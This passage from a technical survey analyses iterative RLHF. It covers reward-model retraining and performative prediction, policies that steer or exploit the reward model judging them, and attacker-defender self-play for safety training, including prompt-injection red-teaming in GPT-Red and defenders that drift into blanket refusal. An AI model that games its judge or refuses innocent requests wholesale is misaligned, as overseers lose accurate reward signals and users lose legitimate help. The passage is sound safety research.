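With ε = 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. The better response still gains relative to the worse one, but the signals now add up to +0.10, slightly above zero. With this change, training no longer collapsed and did not need a lower learning rate.

Asghari and colleagues show the effect but don't explain its cause. The cause may be that lowering a response's probability doesn't determine which outputs gain it. Their method samples each token from the five most likely ones, so any probability that moves to other tokens may not show up in the training samples. The nudge slightly raises the probability of every sampled response, which would move probability back to those five tokens. The KL penalty offers limited protection against slow drift because it ties the policy to a moving average of its own recent weights.

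The collapse they describe is a single fall without recovery, so it is closer to the behavior of Wolf and colleagues' continued policies than to a cycle. The nudge addresses a weakness in the policy's update but does not correct the reward model's errors.

Asghari and colleagues also tested long rounds, retraining both models from their starting points on all the data after every 25,600 choices. With up to 200,000 choices available, this allows nearly eight rounds. It did much better than a single round, and they note that shorter rounds help more but soon require too much computation. But they selected the best checkpoint from each training run, so the published scores would not show a drop in performance within a round.

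Their most efficient method combined frequent updates and the nudge with a search for the most informative comparisons. It needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a single round of RLHF with 200,000. The same simulated judge provided the training choices and measured the win rates, so we can't tell from these results whether the policy learned to exploit that judge.

### Reweighting old comparisons

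New comparisons cost money and time. Ackermann and colleagues instead retrain the reward model on the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. If π₁ is the policy that wrote the responses and π is the current one, a pair's weight is

[π(y₊|x) × π(y₋|x)] / [π₁(y₊|x) × π₁(y₋|x)].

In the length example, once the average length has risen from 300 to 420 words, a pair of 420-word answers gets about 3,000 times the weight of a pair of 300-word answers. With unlimited data, the reward model would learn the same slope as from new comparisons of the current policy's answers. In practice, only about 2 per cent of the old answers are that long, so a handful of pairs would largely determine the slope.

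To reduce this problem, the researchers flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which shrinks the 3,000-fold difference to less than 1 per cent. The raw weights of a language model's responses can differ far more, but even a ratio of e¹⁰⁰ becomes only 1.1. The flattened weights are therefore nearly equal, so the retrained reward model may be only slightly better suited to the current policy.

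The method nevertheless beat ordinary RLHF in all six combinations of model and task tested. Only one combination, in which a 1-billion-parameter model wrote summaries, was run with several seeds. Its win rate against reference summaries, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reward model, rose from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that Ackermann and colleagues also make the latest policy the new reference for the KL penalty each time they retrain the reward model. In a comparison with one seed per method, most of the gain over ordinary RLHF came with the new reference. Ordinary RLHF won 59.6 per cent of the time, and moving the reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5 per cent. Adding the retraining gave 68.6 per cent with two stages and 71.7 per cent with three.

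In the length example, if each round starts from the latest policy, uses it as the reference and learns the correct slope there, the round multiplies the deviation from 400 words by −0.2. The average length then goes from 300 to 420, 396 and 401. It keeps approaching 400 only while the policy's answers stay varied enough for training to shift the average.

Policies that continued from the previous round failed in Wolf and colleagues' experiment but improved in Ackermann and colleagues'. The KL penalty may explain the difference. Its weight was 0.05 in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment, 500 times as large as in Wolf and colleagues', although the reward scales may not be comparable. No experiment longer than a few rounds has yet varied both the penalty's weight and whether the policy restarts each round, so it is unclear how strong a penalty a continued policy needs.

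## A policy that shapes its own judge

When training runs in rounds, each new reward model learns from responses that the previous one helped to shape. Similar loops arise wherever a prediction affects what it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of when retraining settles in such loops. More recent work on RLHF examines what changes if the policy's training accounts for the policy's effect on the reward model that judges it.

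### Retraining on data that the model has changed

In performative prediction, the data people produce depends on which model is in use, so each model has its own data distribution. Retraining fits a new model to the data produced under the current one. A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

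s < c/L.

The *sensitivity* s limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The *strong convexity* c is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, and the *smoothness* L limits how much its gradient changes when the model or a data point moves by one unit. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most sL/c.

Suppose a navigation service predicts a delay of f minutes on a road. A higher prediction makes more drivers avoid the road, so the real delay is 30 − bf minutes, or zero if that is negative. Each retraining replaces the prediction with the latest real delay. For squared error, c and L are equal, so the theorem requires b < 1.

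| Reaction b | Stable prediction | Successive predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 11, 24.5, 17.8, 21.1, 19.4, 20.3 |
| 1 | 15 | 11, 19, 11, 19, 11, 19 |
| 2 | 10 | 11, 8, 14, 2, 26, 0, 30, 0, 30 |

Each retraining multiplies the deviation from the stable prediction by −b. At b = 2, the swings grow until the prediction jumps between 0 and 30. The service predicts a clear road and everyone takes it, so next time it predicts a long delay and everyone stays away. The answer-length example behaved the same way when each reward model learned from only the latest comparisons.

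Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate loan applicants who adjusted some of their details to look less risky. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly, but failed to converge when they reacted strongly. In a version with only two adjustable details, the model oscillated. Single gradient steps, used instead of full retraining, also converged when reactions were weak, even though none of the settings met the relevant theorem's condition for convergence. Such conditions can therefore be stricter than necessary.

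A penalty can damp the oscillation. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, adds δf² to the squared error, which changes the multiplier in the road example to −b/(1 + δ). With b = 2 and δ = 1.5, the multiplier is −0.8, so the prediction settles, but at 6.7 minutes, while drivers face a delay of 16.7. Hardt also shows how to find the true stable point from two retrainings if the reaction is linear. The predictions 11, 8 and 14 change by −3 and then by 6. The second change is −2 times the first, so b = 2 and the stable prediction is 10, which retraining would never reach.

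Keeping old data also helps here. If the service predicts the average of all the delays so far, its predictions at b = 2 are 11, 8, 11 and 10, and then stay at 10.

Some problems have no single stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts more than one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that a random choice among all the models of a run is still stable, however the data depend on the model, if the training method's average regret goes to zero. Retraining on all outcomes so far meets this condition. Retraining on only the latest outcome doesn't, because its predictions are off by 1 every time, while a constant prediction of one half would be off by only 0.5.

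Even where stable models exist, they can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once the reaction is strong enough for retraining to push models apart, finding a stable model soon becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Piliouras and Yu (2022) prove in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that when several predictors learn about the same outcome, large learning rates can produce chaos.

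A stable model also may not have the lowest error. Suppose a model predicts an event with probability q, and the event then happens with probability 0.6 + 0.2q. The stable prediction is 75 per cent, which matches the event's actual probability. But a prediction of 83 per cent has a lower squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although the event then happens only 77 per cent of the time. The exaggerated prediction makes the outcome more certain and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues, who give an example of this form, call the model with the lowest error on its own data *performatively optimal*. They show that it lies close to the stable model when the sensitivity is low. Training that accounts for a model's influence can therefore lower its measured error while moving its predictions further from the true probabilities.

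### The policy as leader

In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader moves first, anticipating the reply, and a follower then gives its best reply. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) treats the policy, with weights θ, as the leader and the reward model, with weights φ, as the follower. For each policy, the reward model trains until it fits the data from that policy as well as possible, which gives it the weights φ*(θ). This is a reasonable approximation if the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates.

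Write J(θ, φ) for the usual objective, average reward minus the KL penalty. The leader's objective is J(θ, φ*(θ)), the score that the policy gets from the reward model its own responses produce. By the chain rule,

total gradient = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, the *steering term*, accounts for how the policy changes the training data, how that data changes the reward model's weights, and how those weights change the policy's reward.

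A variation on the length example shows both terms at work. The ideal answer is again 400 words, x is an answer's length minus the ideal in hundreds of words, and the true score is −x²/2. The reward model can still only add w points per hundred words. This time each comparison sets an answer from the current policy against a 300-word answer from the early policy, as in the paper's set-up for comparisons. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose all the current policy's answers have about the same length. The slope that fits the comparisons is then

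w = (1 − x)/2.

Here the policy's reward is its lead over the 300-word answer, w(x + 1). With w fixed, another hundred words adds w points. But longer answers also lower the slope w that the reward model will learn, which reduces the reward by (x + 1)/2 points per hundred words.

| Current length (words) | Usual gradient | Steering term | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
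| 400 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.00 |
| 450 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| 500 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

If the policy takes small steps and has no KL penalty, ordinary training stops at 500 words, where answers are as far from the ideal as at the start. With the steering term, the total gradient is −x, the slope of the true score, so training stops at 400 words. The failure depends on the comparison answers being fixed. If people compared pairs of the current policy's own answers, the learned slope would reach zero at 400 words and ordinary training would stop there too.

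### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues also write the steering term as a bonus or penalty for each response. This bonus or penalty measures how much the policy's average reward would change if the reward model's training data contained slightly more of that response. Adding it to the ordinary reward gives the *effective reward*, which a policy must maximise to be the best possible leader.

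Standard RLHF omits the steering term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this can cause *alignment collapse*, in which the policy moves towards responses that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. An appendix describes a somewhat different process, in which retraining corrects an error but the policy has already moved on to other overrated responses. This second process could look like the separate mistakes in the tomato gridworld.

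Neither process has to produce a cycle. For a reward model that is a weighted sum of a response's features, the paper proves that ordinary training can settle at a poor solution. The proof assumes that the policy always gives the best response to the current reward model, with a quadratic penalty on large responses. This response points in the same direction as the reward model's weight vector, so every new training example lies on one line, and retraining can change the vector's length but not its direction. If the reward model's learning rate is small and some further conditions hold, the response moves steadily outwards and stops beyond the best point on the line.

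### When foresight improves alignment

The argument for adding the steering term is that retraining corrects scoring mistakes. If a response gets 5 points but deserves 2, collecting more data on it will lower its score. The effective reward already includes this correction, so a policy trained on it gains less from the 5 points.

This argument is exact if the reward model learns true scores by least squares instead of learning from comparisons, and one of its weights adds a constant to every score. The reward model's average score on the training responses then equals their average true score. Those responses come from the current policy, so the leader's objective is the average true score minus the KL penalty. With a penalty on the reward model's weights, the two averages would be only approximately equal.

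The argument is weaker when the reward model learns from comparisons, because its scores then have no fixed zero. In the length example, the reward was the lead over a 300-word answer. Suppose instead that it is w times the total length, so a 300-word answer gets 3w points. The comparisons produce the same w, and ordinary training doesn't change. But the steering term becomes −(x + 4)/2, and the total gradient is zero at 250 words. Training with foresight would make the answers shorter and worse than they were at the start, because short answers cause the reward model to give more points per word.

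This is steering for a higher score, like the exaggerated probability forecast. The paper's exact formula for comparisons allows it because the formula uses the raw score. Gauthier and colleagues note that the steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. They claim only that foresight can improve alignment where standard training collapses, and they do not prove that the leader's best solution is better aligned in general.

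### The correction in practice

Their method, *foresighted policy optimisation* (FPO), adds the steering term to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight γ. The exact term requires the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the reward model. FPO therefore replaces the matrix with the identity and uses the reward model's current weights instead of fully retrained ones. It also considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model learns from true scores U, the correction becomes

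−(r − U) × |∇r|²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the response's score r with respect to the reward model's weights. The squared length can't be negative, so overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. This simplified correction is safer than the exact term, because a response no longer earns a bonus for raising the scores of other responses.

The version for comparisons is less reliable. It multiplies the reward model's overconfidence in a response by the product of two gradients, which can be negative. In the example where the reward is w times the total length, the product is negative for answers shorter than 300 words, so an overrated short answer would gain reward.

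The simplified correction also needs the true score, which developers don't normally have. With k = γ|∇r|², the corrected reward is

(1 − k)r + kU,

a blend of the learned score and the true one. If training improves with this correction, part of the reason may simply be that the policy now learns from true scores directly.

A second version, the *lookahead* correction, estimates the error from the reward model's latest change. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 2.0 to 1.7, the response was probably overrated, and the correction is proportional to −0.3. In the version for single scores, a weight of 1 turns the reward into

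2 × current score − previous score,

which has the same form as the optimistic update in the xy game. The lookahead correction might therefore also damp rotation between a policy and its reward model, but the paper doesn't test this.

### The ten-number simulation

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the version with true scores in a simulation where a response is a list of ten numbers. The true score is 10 at one target point and falls smoothly with distance from it. The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps, and then the reward model trained on the 50 latest responses, five of them new.

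The standard policy moved towards the target at first, then drifted away and never reached the best score. With the correction, the policy came close to the target. The pattern held over five random seeds.

The standard policy did much better with a larger reward model, and at 256 units per layer the collapse largely disappeared. This fits the formula for the steering term, which contains the error r − U. When the reward model scores the policy's responses correctly, the term is zero, so omitting it from ordinary training makes no difference.

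Keeping every past response also let the standard policy approach the best score, even with the small reward model. Increasing the number of stored responses from 1 to 500 did not consistently help. A developer may therefore be able to prevent this kind of collapse without foresight, by using a larger reward model or keeping all the data. Keeping all comparisons also worked better in the four-round experiments with a simulated judge.

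The theory assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best reward model for each policy. The simulation violated this assumption, since the loss had negative curvature in at least one direction at all 81 points where the researchers measured it. Corrections computed with and without the curvature matrix still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This supports replacing the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, at least in this small example.

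### The experiment with Llama

The language-model experiment began with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and ran for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy wrote eight responses of at most 32 tokens to one prompt, and the algorithm chose the one with the highest reward, including the correction if there was one. The policy then trained to imitate that response, and the reward model learned from a comparison between it and a reference response.

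After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the resulting policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true scores against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
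| FPO with true scores against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The first result is far too large to be chance variation between questions. The second is marginal, with a one-sided p-value of 0.029, or about 0.057 in a two-sided test. Each method was trained only once, so the tests don't cover variation between runs. All three models scored about 49 per cent on MMLU, which suggests the gains on TruthfulQA came without a loss of general knowledge.

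The "true scores" in this experiment came from a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the model the policy started from. A response scored higher if the frozen copy assigned its words a higher probability. FPO with true scores therefore favoured responses that the original model was likely to write, much as a KL penalty does. The selection rule itself had no KL penalty, so the higher win rate may partly come from staying closer to the starting model. A comparison with standard training plus a KL penalty would help separate this effect from any other benefit of FPO with true scores.

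Some of the gain may also come from the model being more cautious. The judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements. In the paper's selected examples, the model trained with true scores sometimes declined to answer questions that the standard model answered correctly, including one about whether vaccines permanently change a person's DNA.

The lookahead version does not need true scores to choose a response, although the frozen model still supplied the preferences for training the reward model. Its estimate of whether a response was overrated or underrated was correct in about 93 per cent of cases. The correction changed the choice of response in 224 of the 500 iterations, but the improvement was small.

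The experiment trained only the reward model's final layer. This makes the reward model's loss convex, which brings the experiment closer to the theory, but it also limits which errors the reward model can correct. In the simulation, limited capacity made collapse more likely, so the benefit of FPO might be smaller if all the reward model's weights were trained.

The win rates compare the final models with each other, so they don't show whether the standard model got worse during training or just improved less than the other two. Demonstrating a collapse would require comparing checkpoints of the standard run with each other and with the starting model.

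### Oscillations in two-dimensional plots

In the ten-number simulation, the true score did not oscillate when Gauthier and colleagues plotted it over time, although their plot of the policy's path seemed to show oscillations. They had made the path plot by reducing the ten numbers to two with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

The steady score rules out large swings towards and away from the target, but not movement around it, because the true score in this simulation depends only on distance from the target. A policy that circled at a fixed distance would keep the same score.

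PCA can also make a path look periodic when it is completely random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied paths in which every step goes in a random direction. If the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, about 60 per cent of the variation lies along the first component and about 80 per cent along the first two. The position along component k follows a smooth cosine,

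cos(πkt/n),

where t is the current step and n is the length of the run. The first component therefore goes through half a cycle, the second through a full cycle and the fourth through two. Plotting one component against another gives regular arcs and loops, although the path never repeats.

They found similar curves in real training. In the middle of training ResNet-50, an image network with about 25 million weights, the plotted path strongly resembled a random walk. A language model has many more weights than training steps, so a loop in a PCA plot of its checkpoints is weak evidence of cycling. (The ten-number simulation had far more steps than dimensions, so this result doesn't directly explain its plot.)

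Extending the run tests whether a cycle is real, because a real cycle keeps its period however long the run is. In a random walk of 1,000 steps, the second component completes one cycle in 1,000 steps. If the walk continues to 2,000 steps and the researcher repeats the analysis, that cycle takes 2,000 steps.

A constant distance from the compromise isn't proof of cycling either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied random walks with a pull towards a centre, in which each step first removes a fraction α of the distance to the centre and then adds noise. In many dimensions the walk ends up at a nearly constant distance of

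1/√(α(2 − α))

typical noise steps from the centre, or about 7 when α = 0.01. It wanders at that distance and practically never comes back to where it was. Measuring the distances between checkpoints in the full set of weights can tell such a walk from a real cycle.

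## Attacker and defender models trained against each other

In adversarial safety training, developers reward one language model, the *attacker*, for making another, the *defender*, fail. The attacker rewrites a seed request, the defender answers the rewritten prompt, and a judge scores the answer. Both models learn from the scores, either together or in alternating phases.

The defender has to turn down harmful requests and still help with innocent ones, so the seeds usually include both kinds. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Self-RedTeam, that uses equal numbers of harmful seeds and innocent seeds that resemble them. The attacker earns reward when the defender gives a harmful answer or refuses an innocent request.

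If the attacker's reward is simply the opposite of the defender's, the attacker can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) therefore reward the attacker only when the defender complies on a harmful seed or refuses on an innocent one.

### Four ways the contest can go

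| Course | What happens | What a developer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Both improve | The attacker finds new weaknesses and the defender keeps its old protections | New attackers beat old defenders more often, and old attackers beat new defenders less often |
| Cycling | The defender forgets old attacks and the attacker returns to them | Attacks that had stopped working start to work again several phases later |
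| One side dominates | Nearly every attack fails, or nearly every attack succeeds | All attempts at the same request earn the same reward, and learning stalls |
| Blanket refusal | The defender refuses harmful and innocent requests alike | Attack success falls to almost zero while refusals of innocent requests jump |

Dominance stalls learning because of how many of these systems compute their updates. With GRPO, the method that compares several responses to the same prompt, the attacker might write 16 attacks for each request. The update for each attack is proportional to

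(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If all 16 attacks fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from that request. When each attack independently succeeds with probability p, all 16 fail with probability (1 − p)¹⁶, which is 85 per cent at p = 0.01, 52 per cent at p = 0.04 and close to zero at p = 0.4.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked this signal in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender. Early in training, about 4 per cent of attacks succeeded and 39 per cent of the groups gave the attacker something to learn from. By the end, the figures were 40 and 89 per cent. A safety rule would have stopped any run that skipped six attacker updates in a row for lack of signal, but no run triggered it.

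Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the judge would rate every answer safe. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would use it, and the defender would then do better by refusing. But because a refusal is never harmful, a defender can easily be safe by refusing everything, so safety alone doesn't show that it is useful. The theorem also doesn't show whether training reaches an equilibrium.

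### Why the defender might forget

Players of rock-paper-scissors can end up in a cycle because they choose without seeing each other's move, whereas a defender sees the prompt before it answers. Paulus and colleagues point out that if training could set the answer to each prompt separately, the best answer would not depend on how often the attacker used that prompt. The defender could then learn each answer once and keep it.

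A real defender uses the same weights for every prompt. Once the attacker stops using an attack, training no longer maintains the defence against it, and updates for newer attacks may undo that defence. The attacker can then gain reward by returning to the old attack. The same forgetting occurs with two fixed datasets, but here the attacker's reward brings the old data back once the defender has become weak against it.

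Ambiguous prompts could cause cycling even without forgetting. Suppose the attacker can rewrite a harmful seed and an innocent one into the same prompt. If most of these prompts come from harmful seeds, the defender should refuse. The attacker then gains more by using innocent seeds, which makes answering the better choice for the defender, and the attacker returns to harmful seeds. Both Self-RedTeam and the system of Paulus and colleagues penalise rewritten prompts that lose the seed's intent, which should make such overlaps rarer.

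### A table of every attacker against every defender

If 40 per cent of attacks succeed against the current defender throughout a run, both models may be improving at the same pace, or they may be cycling. The success rate measures only how strong the models are relative to each other.

A perfect defence score can be misleading. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, placed a deliberately minimal filter in front of a language model and ran thirty rounds of attacks. The filter had a defence rate of 100 per cent without blocking anything, because the model refused every attack.

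To tell improvement from cycling, a developer can save checkpoints of both models and test every attacker against every defender. In the invented example below, models with the same number come from the same point in training, and each cell shows the percentage of attacks that succeed.

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 1 | 40 | 10 | 5 if improving, 80 if cycling |
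| Attacker 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| Attacker 3 | 90 if improving, 10 if cycling | 80 | 40 |

The improving run and the cycling run agree in seven of the nine cells and differ only in the two off-diagonal corners. In both runs, the diagonal, which is all that an ordinary training curve shows, stays at 40. The cells next to the diagonal look like progress in both, since each new attacker beats the previous defender and each new defender resists the previous attacker. In the corners of the cycling run, however, defender 3 no longer resists attacker 1, and attacker 3 has returned to attacks that defender 1 could already resist.

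If both corners are high, the defender has forgotten old attacks but the attacker hasn't yet gone back to them. This could be forgetting without a cycle, or training could still be in its first cycle. The developer also needs several checkpoints per cycle, because checkpoints exactly one cycle apart would all behave alike and give 40 in every cell.

The test takes relatively little compute. With ten checkpoints of each model and 200 attacks from each attacker checkpoint, it requires 2,000 attacks and 20,000 answers, while each of Tava's runs generated almost 37,000 attacks in training. With 200 independent attacks per cell, the standard error is at most about 3.5 percentage points, far less than the differences in the corner cells. An attacker that tries out attacks on the defender before choosing one needs a fresh set for each pairing, which takes more compute.

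### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with different instructions for each role. The model reasons before each move, and the other role receives only the result. Liu and colleagues normalise rewards separately for each role, which they found critical for training a single model on opposite rewards.

The xy game shows what sharing weights can change. If x and y had to be the same number w, one role would move it by −ηw and the other by +ηw, so it would never change. The instructions let the same weights behave differently in each role. With two shared weights, x = a + b and y = a − b, and a simultaneous update becomes

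new a = a + 2ηb
new b = b − 2ηa.

This is the outward spiral again, so sharing weights doesn't by itself prevent cycling.

Paulus and colleagues use separate models for the attacker and defender. They argue that a model able to write harmful attacks is necessarily unsafe as a defender, and that sharing weights might make the attacker refuse to attack.

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter defender, one through self-play and the other on a fixed set of attacks. Both also trained on ordinary helpful answers. On the harmful prompts of WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised requests, attacks succeeded 74.2 per cent of the time against the original model, 50.5 per cent after training on fixed attacks and 37.2 per cent after self-play. On another benchmark, the two versions had nearly equal attack success rates of 10.4 and 10.6 per cent. During training, the version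 that faced fixed attacks had looked better because it quickly reached near-perfect harmlessness against them.

They also trained an attacker against a fixed defender. Its attacks became steadily less varied, until 86 per cent used the same tactic. In self-play, the attacks stayed varied throughout training, and no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent. The measurements of variety over time are averages of three runs.

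A changing defender may only delay this narrowing. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured diversity as the average distance between attacks on the same request, with the untrained attacker's diversity set to 1. After 12 attacker updates, diversity was 0.50 against a frozen defender and 0.89 against one that kept learning. After 24 updates, it was 0.52 and 0.55. Each condition had only one run, and the set-up differed from Self-RedTeam's in many ways, so it is unclear whether Self-RedTeam's attacks would also have narrowed eventually.

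Tava's results also suggest that the defender wasn't driving the attacker from one kind of attack to another. New attacks that resembled earlier successes were about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, and this advantage did not noticeably shrink after the defender's updates. In the last four attacker updates, 57 to 65 per cent of training attacks succeeded, about the same share as against the frozen defender. The attacker seems to have been pulling ahead, perhaps because each defender update had only about 12 steps.

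Variety at any one time doesn't rule out cycling either. An attacker could always use five tactics and still change which one it favours in a repeating order.

### Giving the attacker a head start

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the defender dominated when both models started from scratch, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. They therefore trained the attacker first, against a frozen defender, and then alternated, training each model for ten steps at a time. *MAGIC* (2026) and *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) also train the attacker first, using examples.

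With the head start, the attacker earned high rewards at first and the defender struggled. The defender then improved, and both models' rewards fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps. The table shows the effect of removing the head start or switching between the models at every step. The figures are average attack success rates over three runs of 300 steps, with the standard deviation between runs.

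| Version | HarmBench (%) | WildJailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9 ± 1.2 | 21.8 ± 5.4 |
| No head start for the attacker | 7.1 ± 1.5 | 32.1 ± 16.9 |
| Switching every step | 6.0 ± 1.8 | 22.9 ± 6.6 |

The head start seems to help, although the results without it vary widely on WildJailbreak. Switching every step instead of every ten made little difference, but the comparison did not include phases of hundreds of steps, which would give the defender more time to forget.

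Bullwinkel and colleagues describe all the versions as stable because the defender stayed helpful on innocent requests. This rules out blanket refusal, but a defender could stay helpful while its resistance to particular attacks rose and fell. The 300-step runs also ended before the step at which rewards levelled off in the longer run.

Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable in their own system, where rewards were erratic and the defender got worse. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed, one at a time, the head start, the ten-step phases and the separate normalisation of different rewards, and training stayed stable in each case. The difference between the two results remains unexplained.

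Their attacker still narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. Two methods that keep the attacker's choice of words more random did not restore a variety of strategies. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly or training against several defenders.

### Keeping past opponents

Training against a pool of past opponents is an old idea in game theory. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player gives the best reply to the whole record of the other's past moves rather than only the latest one.

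Suppose an attacker can use style A or style B and a defender can guard against only one of them. If each responds to the other's latest move, the attacker uses A, the defender guards against A, the attacker switches to B, the defender guards against B, and the attacker goes back to A. If each responds to all of the other's past moves, the switches become rarer and the share of each style approaches one half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these shares converge to a solution in every two-player game with finitely many moves in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Her proof applies only to the shares, and the players can keep switching moves forever.

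A pool can help more when the defender can resist both styles at once. Training on old and new attacks together then moves the defender towards handling them all, just as training on two compatible datasets moves a model towards a setting that satisfies both. Old attacks in the pool serve the same purpose as old comparisons in retraining a reward model.

The best-known large example is AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that reached grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019. It trained in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier players as opponents. The league matched players more often with opponents that tended to beat them, so they didn't spend most of their training on weak ones. It also included *exploiters*, which trained to find weaknesses in the other players.

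Averaging over an opponent's recent behaviour doesn't replace keeping a pool of old opponents. In the xy game, if each learner responds to a moving average of the other's recent values, it responds later and the circle widens faster. Paulus and colleagues nevertheless got much better results when they used moving averages of both models' weights to generate the training data. Without the averages, attack success rose from 4.7 to 19.9 per cent on HarmBench and from 8.5 to 49.5 per cent on WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the averages keep the models from overfitting to recent changes, which is a different benefit from remembering old opponents.

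Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, store past failures instead of past models. Their system, Safety Self-Play, also uses one model in both roles. When the defender answers an attack badly, the attack goes into a pool, and later training repeats the attacks with the highest values of

(1 − latest reward) + c √(ln N / (n + 1)),

where N is the size of the pool, n is how often training has repeated the attack, and c is a constant. The first term favours attacks that the defender still handles badly and the second favours those it has rarely revisited. With c = 1 and 100 attacks in the pool, an attack with a reward of 0.2 that training has repeated eight times scores 1.5. One with a reward of 0.4 that it has never repeated scores 2.7, so it goes first.

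Replay lowered the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B from about 5.1 to 2.0 per cent, averaged over six kinds of attack. The drop for Mistral3-8B was smaller, from about 6.5 to 5.3 per cent.

However, the system deletes an attack from the pool once the defender handles it well enough. This keeps training focused on unsolved cases, but if the defender later loses its resistance to a deleted attack, it won't train on that attack again until the attacker rediscovers it, which is how a cycle starts. Occasionally retesting the deleted attacks would prevent this.

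Safety Self-Play also gives the defender full reward for refusing and, unlike Self-RedTeam, doesn't include innocent requests in the reward. In a test of excessive caution, the trained models refused about a quarter of the safe prompts, so the defender had not learned to refuse everything. The four other defences in the comparison refused more, between 28 and 36 per cent.

### GPT-Red and its many defenders

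*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published experiment of this kind, in which OpenAI trained an attacker with about as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its production models. Much of the training concerned *prompt injection*, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The defender earned reward for ignoring the planted instructions and finishing its original task, so it couldn't earn that reward by refusing everything.

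In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different strengths rewarded it for finding each one's particular weaknesses. In a run with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one did not always work on the others. For the final run, the researchers used a range of past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders, then used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6.

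Wallace and colleagues call self-play training "healthy and stable" based on smaller, controlled experiments. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. The same pattern would appear if the attacker were returning to old strategies. But the defender's resistance to attacks from outside the training run rose almost steadily, which would be unlikely if it kept losing old protections.

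The strongest evidence comes from testing attacker checkpoints against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every defender. In a cycle like the one in the three-by-three table, attacker 3 would have done worse than attacker 2 against defender 1. Early attackers did poorly, as would also be expected if the defender kept what it had learned.

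These results are good evidence against a large cycle in that experiment. But the cross-checkpoint test covered one type of task, in which the attacker tries to make the defender break a higher-priority instruction. It also used a smaller model as the defender, so it doesn't show that the final, much larger run had no cycles.

### What the other experiments could have detected

Most of the other experiments filled in fewer cells of the checkpoint table. The training curves for Self-RedTeam and for the method of Bullwinkel and colleagues track each model only against its current opponent, so they cover only the table's diagonal. The models could still be cycling even if those rewards level off. The main safety results for both methods compare finished models on fixed benchmarks, where a cycle would show up only as a better or worse score depending on when training stopped.

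Tava tested every attacker checkpoint against the untrained defender, which adds a full column of results. But that defender had not learned to resist any of the attacker's strategies, so an attacker returning to an old strategy would still do well against it. Testing them against a defender from the middle of the run would be more informative.

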